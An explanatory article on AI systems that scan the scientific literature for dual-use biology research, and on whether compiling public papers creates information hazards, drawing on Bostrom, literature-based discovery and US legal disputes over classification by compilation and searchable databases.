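# AI monitoring of dual-use research and the hazards of aggregation

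## What an information hazard is, and what gathering public facts can add

AI monitoring of dual-use research is the use of AI systems to search the scientific literature, most often in biology, for papers whose results someone could use to cause harm. The systems score and summarize the papers they find, and the people who run them pass the results to funders, journals or governments. This helps officials identify risks when biologists publish more than anyone can read. But a list of risky papers may also help someone with bad intentions, even if every paper on it is already public, because it brings together work that was scattered over hundreds of journals.

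### Information hazards and dual-use research

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes rumors and errors, which do damage in other ways, but it is otherwise broad enough to include spoilers for a soccer match. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the various harms are. Calling something an information hazard therefore leaves open how large the risk is and what benefits might offset it.

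Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. For example, knowing only that a fission bomb is possible helps a capable team that wants to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if the material is already public. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary faces "a vast search task" in choosing among countless ways to do harm, and that anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens it. So the better defenders are at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

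Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. Much of biology fits this definition. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) gave the example of research on how a common medicine works, which is ordinary pharmacology but could in principle help someone trying to make the medicine ineffective. They saw no clear line between such findings and harmless ones.

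Governments have nevertheless defined a narrower class, called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* defines it as life sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives a slightly different definition, in which misuse requires only minor modification of the results or none.

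US funding rules are no longer based on the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). On July 28, 2026, the government released a policy that bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that enhances the properties of a biological agent in dangerous ways) and tightens review and reporting for the life sciences generally, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy replaces the 2024 rules on DURC, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The term is still a useful description, and it was the official one during most of the disputes worth studying.

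Under both versions of the DURC definition, reviewers decide whether a research project, or the paper that comes out of it, crosses the threshold. A list of a hundred published papers is not a research project, so if none of the papers crosses the threshold, neither version gives a clear reason to review the list.

### How a literature monitor works

A literature monitor is a system that collects research papers, scores them for risk and reports the results. It typically starts with a feed of titles and abstracts from journals and from preprint servers, the sites where scientists post drafts before peer review. A filter removes most of the papers. The filter may be a set of search terms or a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which papers to keep. The remaining papers can be scored by a person with the right training, or by a language model that answers a fixed set of questions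 about each paper and turns the answers into a number. The system then sends someone a summary of single papers or of a whole field.

Researchers have already run surveys of this kind over collections of preprints, and governments are interested in them too. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the 2026 US policy provides for an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, though the group could do this with or without AI.

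The stages add different things. Collecting abstracts adds almost nothing, because public indexes already do it. Filtering saves time. Scoring adds a judgment that the papers' authors may never have made, and a summary of several papers can contain a claim that appears in none of them. If the finished report reaches readers beyond the people who ordered it, those readers also learn that somebody found these papers worrying.

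The monitor can cause these harms without malfunctioning. Bostrom separately lists information systems that work exactly to specification but serve a harmful purpose. His example is a government database on citizens. A privacy advocate may fear that hackers will break into it, and also that it will work perfectly and a worse government will one day inherit it. Similarly, the more accurate a monitor's list of dangerous research is, the more damage it does if it leaks.

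### A conclusion found in no single source

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which the blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm in the cold. Some published articles showed that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and easily clumping platelets (the cells that form clots). Others showed that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had proposed the connection before. Swanson found it by going through titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*.

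It was also correct to a fair extent. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a clinical trial that supported the idea. The full results of that trial are a little more mixed than Swanson's short letter suggests. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long their fingers withstood the cold before an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. But the researchers concluded that the oil helped only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and not those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease. Joining the two literatures produced a good lead, but it took an experiment to learn which patients the oil helped.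 Any conclusion drawn purely from reading, benign or harmful, is uncertain in the same way.

Swanson's method grew into a field called literature-based discovery. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) surveyed its progress since 2000, from graphs that link concepts across papers to large language models. Programs can now do in bulk what Swanson did by reading lists of titles. A recent tool, SKiM-GPT, finds, ranks and evaluates hypotheses from the biomedical literature. The Morgridge Institute, where the tool's developers work, reported that its evaluations matched those of four scientists on 13 of 14 hypotheses. The test was small, and agreeing with experts about what the literature supports is easier than being right about biology.

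### Search cost

Making facts faster to find is a less dramatic effect than discovery, but probably a more common one. In an invented, harmless example, a database holds 10,000 abstracts, 20 of which concern a rare side effect of a drug. Someone who reads the whole database reads 500 abstracts for each relevant one. A monitor scans the same database and returns 40 abstracts, 16 of them relevant, so someone who reads that list reads 2.5 abstracts for each relevant one, 200 times fewer. At a minute per abstract, the reading time falls from about 167 hours, a month of full-time work, to 40 minutes.

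The monitor in this example misses four of the 20 relevant abstracts, and more than half of its list is irrelevant. The missing four would matter a good deal to a drug regulator, who has to know about every case, but someone who needs only one or two good examples would not notice. So errors that make a monitor disappointing for its intended users may do little to reduce its usefulness to someone looking for a single usable result.

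However, the factor of 200 overstates the list's advantage, since few people would read a database from end to end. Suppose a keyword search returns 400 abstracts, 15 of them relevant. The reader then goes through about 27 abstracts for each relevant one, which makes the list about 11 times better. A specialist who has followed the drug for years may not need to search at all, so the list would save them almost no time.

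Bostrom also counted the reverse effect as a hazard, in which irrelevant information buries relevant information and makes it harder to find. When the relevant information is dangerous, though, this gives some protection, even if nobody planned it. Lewis and colleagues discussed this as a form of "security by obscurity", which can be as simple as not drawing attention to a possible misuse. They doubted that it would last as the literature became more accessible. An effective AI monitor removes this protection for anyone who sees its output.

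### Judgment about what matters

Finding a connection is different from recognizing that it matters, as the fish oil case also illustrates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything sharing intermediate concepts with Raynaud's disease. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared concepts and 1,512th on a more refined statistical measure. Swanson had not searched in this open-ended way, so the result doesn't count against the original discovery. But although the list contained the right answer, more than a thousand other candidates ranked above it, and a reader with no sense of the subject would have had little reason to pick it out.

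A risk score supplies the judgment needed to tell an important paper from a trivial one, so a person who lacks that judgment can find the important papers by sorting a column of numbers. US secrecy specialists have long drawn a similar distinction between arranging facts and adding expertise. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on when the government should classify a collection of unclassified items, separates collections that merely arrange existing facts, which a clerk could prepare, from those to which the compiler adds expert selection or comment. A scored list of papers belongs with the second kind if the scores are good. If they are bad, the list may lead an adversary to pursue many useless papers, but that is a poor safeguard.

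### Attention

Drawing attention to a danger can increase it, even without giving any technical detail. After the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. The files included a message to Atif, dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quoted it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by frequently warning that they were simple to make.

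Al-Zawahiri's message states an attention hazard very plainly, although it is one man's account of where al-Qaeda's interest came from. Pita and Gunaratna thought the warnings were possibly those of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had appeared on television with a bag of sugar in November 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead attributed the interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet was right, defenders would have gained nothing by keeping quiet, because an attack and not a warning drew al-Qaeda's attention. The message also gives a small example of how information can make further searching easier. Al-Zawahiri reported that a book he had been reading on the subject had led him to further references.

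Secrecy can also call attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide information may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues found the same problem with late attempts at secrecy, since a public dispute over whether a result should have been published advertises the result. A monitor whose flags lead to visible withdrawals or redactions could draw readers to the papers it flagged.

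### What a list leaves unchanged

A list of papers does not change what the papers contain or give the reader laboratory skills, equipment or materials. Al-Qaeda's program had the idea and the reading matter from the start, but it still failed. In the same message, al-Zawahiri argued that the fastest and cheapest course was to look for a specialist. The program began in May 1999 on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist it recruited complained of a shortage of money and failed to obtain the necessary materials, and al-Zawahiri dismissed the recruit in 2000. A second attempt under another man collapsed when the US-led coalition intervened in late 2001. This one failure does not show what a richer or better-staffed group could do.

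Lewis and colleagues suggested that many misuses require several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to disclose. That piece may be tacit knowledge, which scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. A literature monitor can gather only what someone has written. Gathering published information could still add to the risk, however, because information can sometimes substitute for a resource that a malicious group lacks.

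The risk also depends on who is reading. Lewis and colleagues argued that publicizing an easily found result adds little risk if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, since they already know it or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, even an easy result may help some of them past an obstacle that would have stopped them. The people a list of papers helps most in finding material are often the least able to use it. The reader to worry about is probably in between, competent in a laboratory but new to the particular field.

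Lewis and colleagues count a piece of information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". Everything in a collection may already be widely available, so a monitor, database or map of the literature has to be judged by what a reader can do with it that the same reader could not do with the separate sources. This comparison has to allow for limited time and skill, since in principle anybody can read 10,000 abstracts. It also measures the benefit to a funder or a vaccine researcher.

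## Classification by compilation in United States law

US officials have long had to decide whether a collection of documents can be more sensitive than anything in it. The current rule is section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526*, President Obama's December 2009 order on classified information (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009). It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal.

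The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government. Its director, Michael Thomas, cited the order as the source of the classification rules in ISOO's August 2026 post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

### The two conditions

To qualify for classification, information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must also fall into one of the order's categories, such as military operations or weapons of mass destruction. An official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

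In a hypothetical example, a naval base posts three notices on separate web pages. One cancels leave for a ship's crew from May 10, another announces a large food delivery on May 11, and the third closes part of the harbor to pleasure boats on the morning of May 12. Anyone who reads all three can guess that the ship sails on May 12. The sailing date concerns military operations, so it meets the standards for classification if an official can explain how an enemy would use it. None of the notices mentions a sailing, so no single notice reveals the date. Officials could therefore classify a file containing all three.

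Small changes to the example would change the result. If the notices showed only that the base is busier in May than in April, the reader would learn something new, but no official could describe any damage it would cause. If the harbor notice gave the ship's departure as the reason for the closure, that notice alone would reveal the date, so classifying the file would not protect it.

On the wording of section 1.7(e), officials could not classify a file only because it saves readers search time, since saving time reveals no additional relationship. They also do not have to consider whether an outsider could assemble the same file. Anyone with a web browser could assemble the one in the example, and most of the argument about classification by compilation is over that possibility.

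### Completeness and official evaluation

NASA's old regulation, *Combination, interrelation or compilation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), set a looser test. It treated a compilation as unclassified unless compiling the information had added "some additional significant factor". For example, it might be secret how the information had been compiled, that it was complete for its purpose, or that it represented an official evaluation.

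Completeness matters because a reader can learn from what is missing. A full inventory of a laboratory's instruments shows which measurements the laboratory cannot make, while a partial inventory does not. An official evaluation adds the agency's opinion. A list of the ten suppliers an agency considers critical is informative even if all ten are in the phone book. A literature monitor that is presented as covering a whole field and scores each paper for a government client adds both completeness and official evaluation.

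NASA (2013) replaced this text with the two conditions from the executive order. It described the overall rule changes as "nonsubstantive", which suggests that its officials did not think they were giving anything up. Under the new text, completeness no longer counts by itself, and someone has to show what association it reveals. That would be easy for the inventory of instruments. An official evaluation fits the new wording less well, because an agency's opinion of an item is not obviously a relationship between items. The agency could, however, try to classify the opinion separately as new information.

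### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, argued against most classification by compilation in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a 1991 report for the Department of Energy that later became a book chapter. He reasoned that if the government does not protect the individual items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the compilation anyway costs money and damages the credibility of the classification system, which depends on people taking its markings seriously.

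Quist also argued from what classifiers called the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that nobody may divide classified information so finely that every part is unclassified. He explained it with a picture cut into puzzle pieces. If the picture is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, or anyone could assemble the whole. Quist concluded that if every piece is truly unclassified, putting the pieces together cannot reveal a secret. When a compilation does reveal one, somebody made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one or more of the pieces. To avoid such mistakes, he wanted classifiers to assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified material.

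Quist put a version of this into numbers. If releasing one item at the lowest level of secrecy does 1 unit of damage, an unclassified item by definition does 0, and any number of zeros adds up to 0. This is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, which supporters of the compilation theory deny. The three naval notices, for example, are harmful only together. Under the keystone principle, the base should never have posted all three.

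Quist conceded that documents worth releasing individually may not be worth releasing together if officials weigh risks against benefits, since the risks may add up while the benefits overlap. For example, suppose ten documents each carry a risk of 1 and all provide the same benefit, worth 3. Any one of them is worth releasing, but all ten together carry a risk of 10 for a benefit that is still 3. Decisions about scientific papers usually involve weighing benefits, so this exception may matter more in biology than it did to Quist.

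Quist treated expert additions separately. If a compiler adds a judgment or fact that is secret in itself, or that becomes secret when placed beside the rest, officials should classify the result under the ordinary rules. In Quist's view, then, a compilation is properly secret only when it exposes a fact that already deserved secrecy.

The *Classification of Compilations of Information* chapter also considers whether the labor of compiling information should count as a reason to classify it. Classifiers sometimes withhold scientific data that an adversary could work out unaided, so that the adversary has to do the work. A guideline from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, put the threshold for substantial effort at 15 person-years. Quist declined to extend this reasoning to lists that a clerk could prepare, partly because most US appeals courts did not grant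 copyright for the labor of collecting facts. The distinction is hard to defend if the aim is to delay an adversary, since clerical work also takes time. However, software now does much of this work quickly, so withholding a clerk's list delays an adversary less than it once did.

Rules that depend on quantity can also leave the threshold unclear. Quist cited a puzzle by another specialist, E. Smith, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Smith asked whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, would be classified. Guidance that protected a "substantially complete" list did not settle the question, and the staff who had to apply it lacked the authority to decide for themselves.

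### The government's reply

The Defense Department agreed that officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, except in unusual circumstances where the combination provides "an added factor". But in 1956 a committee appointed by the secretary of defense, made up of a former assistant secretary and four retired senior officers, cited the practice as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible".

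The Army gave a more practical reply in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). A newspaper reporter had requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units, and under an Army regulation the ratings of any single unit were unclassified. A district judge ordered their release, reasoning that different people could obtain the same ratings by asking for one unit at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt at a very early stage and refused the requests. The appeals court sided with the Army and, according to a Department of Justice summary of the case, said that agencies' sworn explanations on classification deserve "the utmost deference". The Army had meanwhile changed its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist later recommended.

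The Army's answer works when the government releases the pieces itself, because it can track requests and stop filling them, but not when the documents are in public libraries or on the open web, where nobody knows who is collecting what.

In July 2008 the Navy told its classifiers in a dozen instructions to consider compilation when they updated their guides, because of the "large volume of data" on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that reported the change, warned that classification by compilation lends itself to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

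### A catalog of research reports

A federal appeals court examined the compilation theory at length in 1987. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, had requested the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The bulletins, published every two weeks, cataloged classified and restricted research reports. Entries gave titles, authors, dates and contract numbers, and some included abstracts. The department withheld all the entries, although each was unclassified on its own. It had already left out Top Secret reports and any entry that itself contained classified information.

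An earlier lawsuit over the same series had the opposite outcome. According to Quist, a district court ordered the department in 1976 to release the unclassified entries in the bulletins' indexes, and the department released the whole document.

Becker (1987) accepted the compilation theory in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, writing for the Third Circuit. The executive order then in force had no separate clause on compilations, but it covered information that could cause damage "in the context of other information". Judge Becker thought context could do harm in several ways. For example, the order in which researchers wrote their reports might reveal something the reports did not. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a court had allowed the government to withhold a chronological list of memo titles partly for this reason, though it left open a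 later claim to the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Becker noted that deleting the dates might solve this problem.

Deleting dates would not help if the danger came from the number of entries. A few entries would probably do little damage, but with enough of them a reader could guess at the whole research program. Becker declined to say how many were too many and deferred to the department. A knowledgeable reader might also draw conclusions from reports on related topics, depending on how much each entry contained.

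The Friends replied that the bulletins would be ambiguous on the most important point, because a project that vanished from them might have failed or might have succeeded and become Top Secret. Becker answered that a hostile nation would still know that one of these was true, and could concentrate its spying on the most promising areas. In this argument, the catalog does harm by showing a foreign analyst where to look for a secret, even though it reveals none. This goes further than the naval example, in which the reader could work out the secret itself.

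Even so, the court vacated the judgment in the department's favor, because nobody had established what was in the entries. The department's witness reported that 9,083 of 12,334 entries for 1983, about 74 percent, had abstracts, but the Friends' expert had looked at four of that year's 26 issues and found very few entries with abstracts. The agency had kept no archival copies of the bulletins, so the department's figure came from a computer file that changed over time. Becker sent the case back to the district court to settle the facts.

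The district court also had to examine a claim that many of the entries already appeared in a catalog available in public libraries. Becker wrote in a footnote that if the public catalog had the same entries in the same form and arrangement, "then there may be no problem". If the arrangement differed, the department might still have a case. This standard is more demanding than the one in section 1.7(e) because it compares the secret collection with what the public can already get, not just with the separate items.

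The district court never gave a written answer. The Friends' lawyer told Quist that by the time the case returned, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The Friends argued that the department could therefore have separated out the harmless parts of the old issues, but the court denied their request. Judge Garth, who had dissented from the 1987 decision, thought the case should not have been sent back. He reasoned that if titles alone could reveal something sensitive, it did not matter how many entries had abstracts.

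### Mosaic theory

Mosaic theory is the argument that officials should withhold harmless-looking information because an adversary could combine it with other information. Classification by compilation rests on the same idea, but section 1.7(e) applies to a collection that exists, so a judge can compare the collection with the individual items in it. Under mosaic theory, an agency may withhold a single record because of what it would reveal when combined with other records, including some the agency has never seen. This makes the agency's claim harder to test, since almost any fact could reveal something alongside the right other facts.

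In a 1982 article, William Webster, then director of the FBI, expressed concern that people could combine records from separate Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with each other, or with what they already knew, and so identify informants or investigations. The article described "Operation Mosaic", a test the FBI had run to study this effect. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who had filed many FOIA requests, asked the FBI for its records on the operation and sued when the response was disappointing.

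On December 20, 2019, the D.C. Circuit ruled largely in Shapiro's favor in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, but for reasons that had little to do with mosaic theory. An internal FBI search record had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one request. The FBI later maintained that all of them were irrelevant or destroyed, without adequately explaining how it knew. A separate search for "Operation Mosaic" had produced five files. Shapiro did not want two of them, which concerned human trafficking and a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI described the other three only as containing counterintelligence and organized crime information, the two areas where Webster had thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The court wanted a better explanation and did not rule on whether mosaic theory is valid.

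A lower court had been more receptive in another of Shapiro's lawsuits. Lawfare reported that in 2017 Judge Randolph Moss allowed the FBI to withhold its internal search records case by case, when a skilled requester could use them to piece together information that the law protects.

### The article in *The Progressive*

Both of these doctrines concern records that the government holds. In 1979 the government made a similar claim over a private citizen's magazine article and went to court to stop its publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to show that official secrecy about it was futile. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, Morland maintained that all the information came from unclassified sources.

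In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which data on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The government also claimed that it could censor even public information if that information became dangerous enough when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other nations already had it or could get it.

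Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction in late March. Warren found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so the opinion does not rest solely on the claim about collated public information. Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill. Even if some of the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant information and ask the right questions. Building a bomb takes a large industrial base and many capable scientists, so Warren did not think that the article would let anyone build one at home. But Warren saw a danger that a medium-sized country might use it as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner. The time saved, which is not a factor in section 1.7(e), was therefore central to this decision.

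The injunction did not last. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. A newspaper then published a letter by Charles Hansen that disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can suppress a synthesis of public facts.

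The Argonne letter is in some ways the better precedent for a literature monitor. It cited material already in print, and the department treated those references as secret. If the department was right about the danger, classifying the letter made some sense, since a list of the right sources would save a foreign weapons program a good deal of reading. But the dispute also attracted people who wanted to prove that the secret was public, so trying to suppress the information helped spread it.

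In a brief that impressed Warren, the Federation of American Scientists foresaw that recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms, might one day present the same conflict between keeping dangerous details secret and allowing necessary public debate.

### Whom the rule binds

The Atomic Energy Act could be applied to a private magazine because it covers a specific kind of nuclear data. Executive Order 13526 covers more subjects, but officials can use it only for information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A list of papers compiled by an agency's literature monitor meets that requirement, as does one that a university compiles for an agency under contract. To be classified, the list would also have to reveal a relationship that no single paper reveals. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research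 that is not clearly related to national security.

If federal employees, contractors or grantees who cannot classify information themselves produce something they believe should be classified, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide. This rule depends on the person recognizing the problem, and a biologist who has built a useful database may not think of it as a potential secret.

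An agency that has declassified and released information may reclassify it only under strict conditions, including that officials can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information". That might be possible for a paper file in one archive, but very difficult for a dataset that people have downloaded.

The order does not cover a private group that compiles open papers with its own money. Its members need no security clearance to read journals, and they hold no government information. Criminal law also gives the government little power to restrict such a group. Quist quoted jury instructions from an espionage trial, approved by a federal appeals court in 1978, under which information in lawfully public sources does not relate to the national defense if the government has made no effort to guard it. Officials worried about a private collection can still ask its owners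 to restrict it, and they have pressured companies that sell database access to do so.

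## Two earlier disputes over public collections

In the mid-1980s, US officials worried about databases of material that was already public. Customers could search them by computer, and officials feared that some were working for the Soviet Union. A similar dispute followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when federal agencies removed maps and data about important sites from their websites. Between the two disputes, the Supreme Court ruled on a related question about criminal records.

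### The Reagan directive and the Poindexter policy

On September 17, 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. According to the directive, which rested partly on mosaic theory, information in government systems, "even if unclassified in isolation", can often reveal highly classified information "when taken in aggregate". Reagan put the secretary of defense in charge of carrying out the policy and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, its national manager. A cabinet-level group was to identify categories of sensitive information outside the government and recommend ways to protect them, though the directive provided only for encouraging, advising and helping private companies.

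The directive had some early support from GAO, the congressional auditing agency, whose report *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it "a positive step". The controversy came from a policy that Vice Admiral John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued under the directive on October 29, 1986. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) defined such information as anything whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could adversely affect national security "or other Federal Government interests", which included economic, agricultural and industrial matters. Each agency head would decide what qualified. Unlike the current rules for classification, Poindexter's definition did not require anyone to describe the damage.

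The policy applied to federal agencies and their contractors, and its text does not mention commercial databases. Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) quoted a Pentagon official, Francis Sobieszczyk, who said that it affected only the government's "own databases and communications links". But at the database companies' convention in New York that November, another Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, had told them that the question was where the government would apply controls, not whether it would protect information. Her boss, Donald Latham, chaired a group that was looking for ways to safeguard information in commercial systems. Sobieszczyk's reading fits the policy's text better, but the companies had good reason to worry.

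One of them was Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases and had nearly 200,000 users. Mead said a team from the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI had asked for the names of its subscribers and asked what it would do if the government restricted information. Under this pressure, Mead removed all the unclassified technical data the government had supplied. It also dropped the National Technical Information Service, a federal operation that distributes research reports. Poindexter's policy did not require Mead to do this. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, complained to Physics Today that the proposed restrictions "could inhibit our nation's own research efforts".

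### What a searchable database added

Supporters of the controls argued that a computer search could piece together a secret from unclassified data and that databases saved an adversary time, though they did not always keep the two arguments separate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress, presented their case mostly as the second argument, saying that databases made information so readily available to foreign governments, competitors and criminals that uncontrolled access threatened national security.

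According to Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987), a Pentagon position paper of September 1984 concluded that the databases saved Soviet military industries "years of scientific research and testing time" and millions of rubles. The position paper cited no evidence. It recommended screening every proposed entry, and either keeping sensitive government information out of public databases or limiting it to US and allied defense contractors.

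The obvious reply was that Soviet readers could buy the same journals. This is a good answer to the claim that databases gave away secrets, but a weaker answer to the claim that they saved time, because searching a shelf of journals is much slower than searching a database. However, the searchable indexes were also sold abroad. Physics Today reported that one of them, Physics Briefs, was available worldwide, including in Eastern Europe, through service centers in Japan, West Germany and the United States. It carried abstracts from SPIN, an American Institute of Physics database that also covered journals translated from Russian. Controls on American companies would therefore certainly have inconvenienced American researchers, but they would have inconvenienced Soviet researchers only if those researchers had no other way to get the same abstracts. Neither side seems to have measured how much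 time a database saved.

### Withdrawal

Library associations, scientific societies, civil liberties groups and the database companies opposed the policy. The leading critic in Congress was Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House government operations committee. He objected mainly to who was making the rules, and called the two directives "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society". In January 1987 Brooks and Representative Dan Glickman introduced H.R. 145, a bill to give the main responsibility for protecting unclassified government computer systems to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards.

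On March 17, 1987, Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, wrote to Brooks that the White House had revoked Poindexter's policy. Poindexter had already left the White House over the Iran-contra affair, a scandal about secret arms sales to Iran, and that same day he refused to answer questions from Brooks's committee. Physics Today suggested that Reagan's advisers wanted to avoid another fight over secrecy during the scandal. If so, the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the argument from aggregation was right.

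Later that year, Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the 1984 directive was still in force and that the NSA still had the lead role. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which moved decisions about unclassified data from the military to a civilian agency, according to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*. Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association called it "a tremendous step forward", though it did not address all of the industry's concerns. The dispute settled who would set the rules but left open whether a searchable collection could be more dangerous than the individual items in it.

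### Practical obscurity

Two years later the Supreme Court accepted a version of that idea in a privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS News correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" of several brothers named Medico. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI compiles these records on millions of people from information that local, state and federal police provide.

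Much of this information was public where it originated. *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, says the correspondent could have obtained arrest records at local courthouses. An appeals court had reasoned that the government therefore had no privacy interest to protect in the FBI's compilation. This reasoning resembles Quist's objection to classifying compilations.

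The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It saw a great difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The scattered records were hard to find, which protected the people named in them, and releasing the summary would remove that protection. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, describes it as the idea that information can be obscure in practice even though some of it is public.

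The Court thus gave legal weight to the effort needed to find information, which section 1.7(e) of the executive order on classification does not. Only part of this reasoning applies to dangerous research.

One difference is who does the harm. A curious neighbor or a prospective employer can hurt a person with an old conviction, but very few neighbors will visit a dozen courthouses, so obscurity protects well against readers like that. A foreign intelligence service or a well-organized terrorist group has more reason to search and more people to do it, so obscurity protects least against the most capable adversaries.

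The FBI was also protecting a different interest, a person's privacy. It released the files of Phillip and Samuel Medico after they died, but refused to release that of Charles, the last living brother. The privacy reason for secrecy weakened with death, whereas a dangerous finding stays dangerous after its authors die. Researchers also usually publish a finding because they want people to read it, so they have no privacy claim against an index that helps readers find it.

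Finally, the decision concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which exists to let the public see what the government is doing. The Society of American Archivists notes that the holding applied to a private citizen's record that the government held as a compilation, not as a record of its own actions. A rap sheet reveals little about the FBI, but a government list of worrying research would reveal what officials fear and perhaps what they have funded, so the public would have a stronger claim to see at least some of it. The decision also only allows an agency to refuse a request, and doesn't allow the government to stop a private company from collecting the same public records.

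### Maps and site data after September 2001

After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies removed maps and other geospatial information from websites and libraries. They had to decide quickly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and imagery for the US military and intelligence services, asked RAND to assess how useful such information would be to an attacker. RAND published its study, *Mapping the Risks*, in March 2004.

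RAND proposed that officials ask the following questions in order:

- **Usefulness:** Would the information help someone choose, locate or attack a site?
- **Uniqueness:** Could an attacker easily get it elsewhere, for example from a company's website or by looking at the site?
- **Benefits and costs:** Would restricting it improve security by enough to justify what the public would lose?

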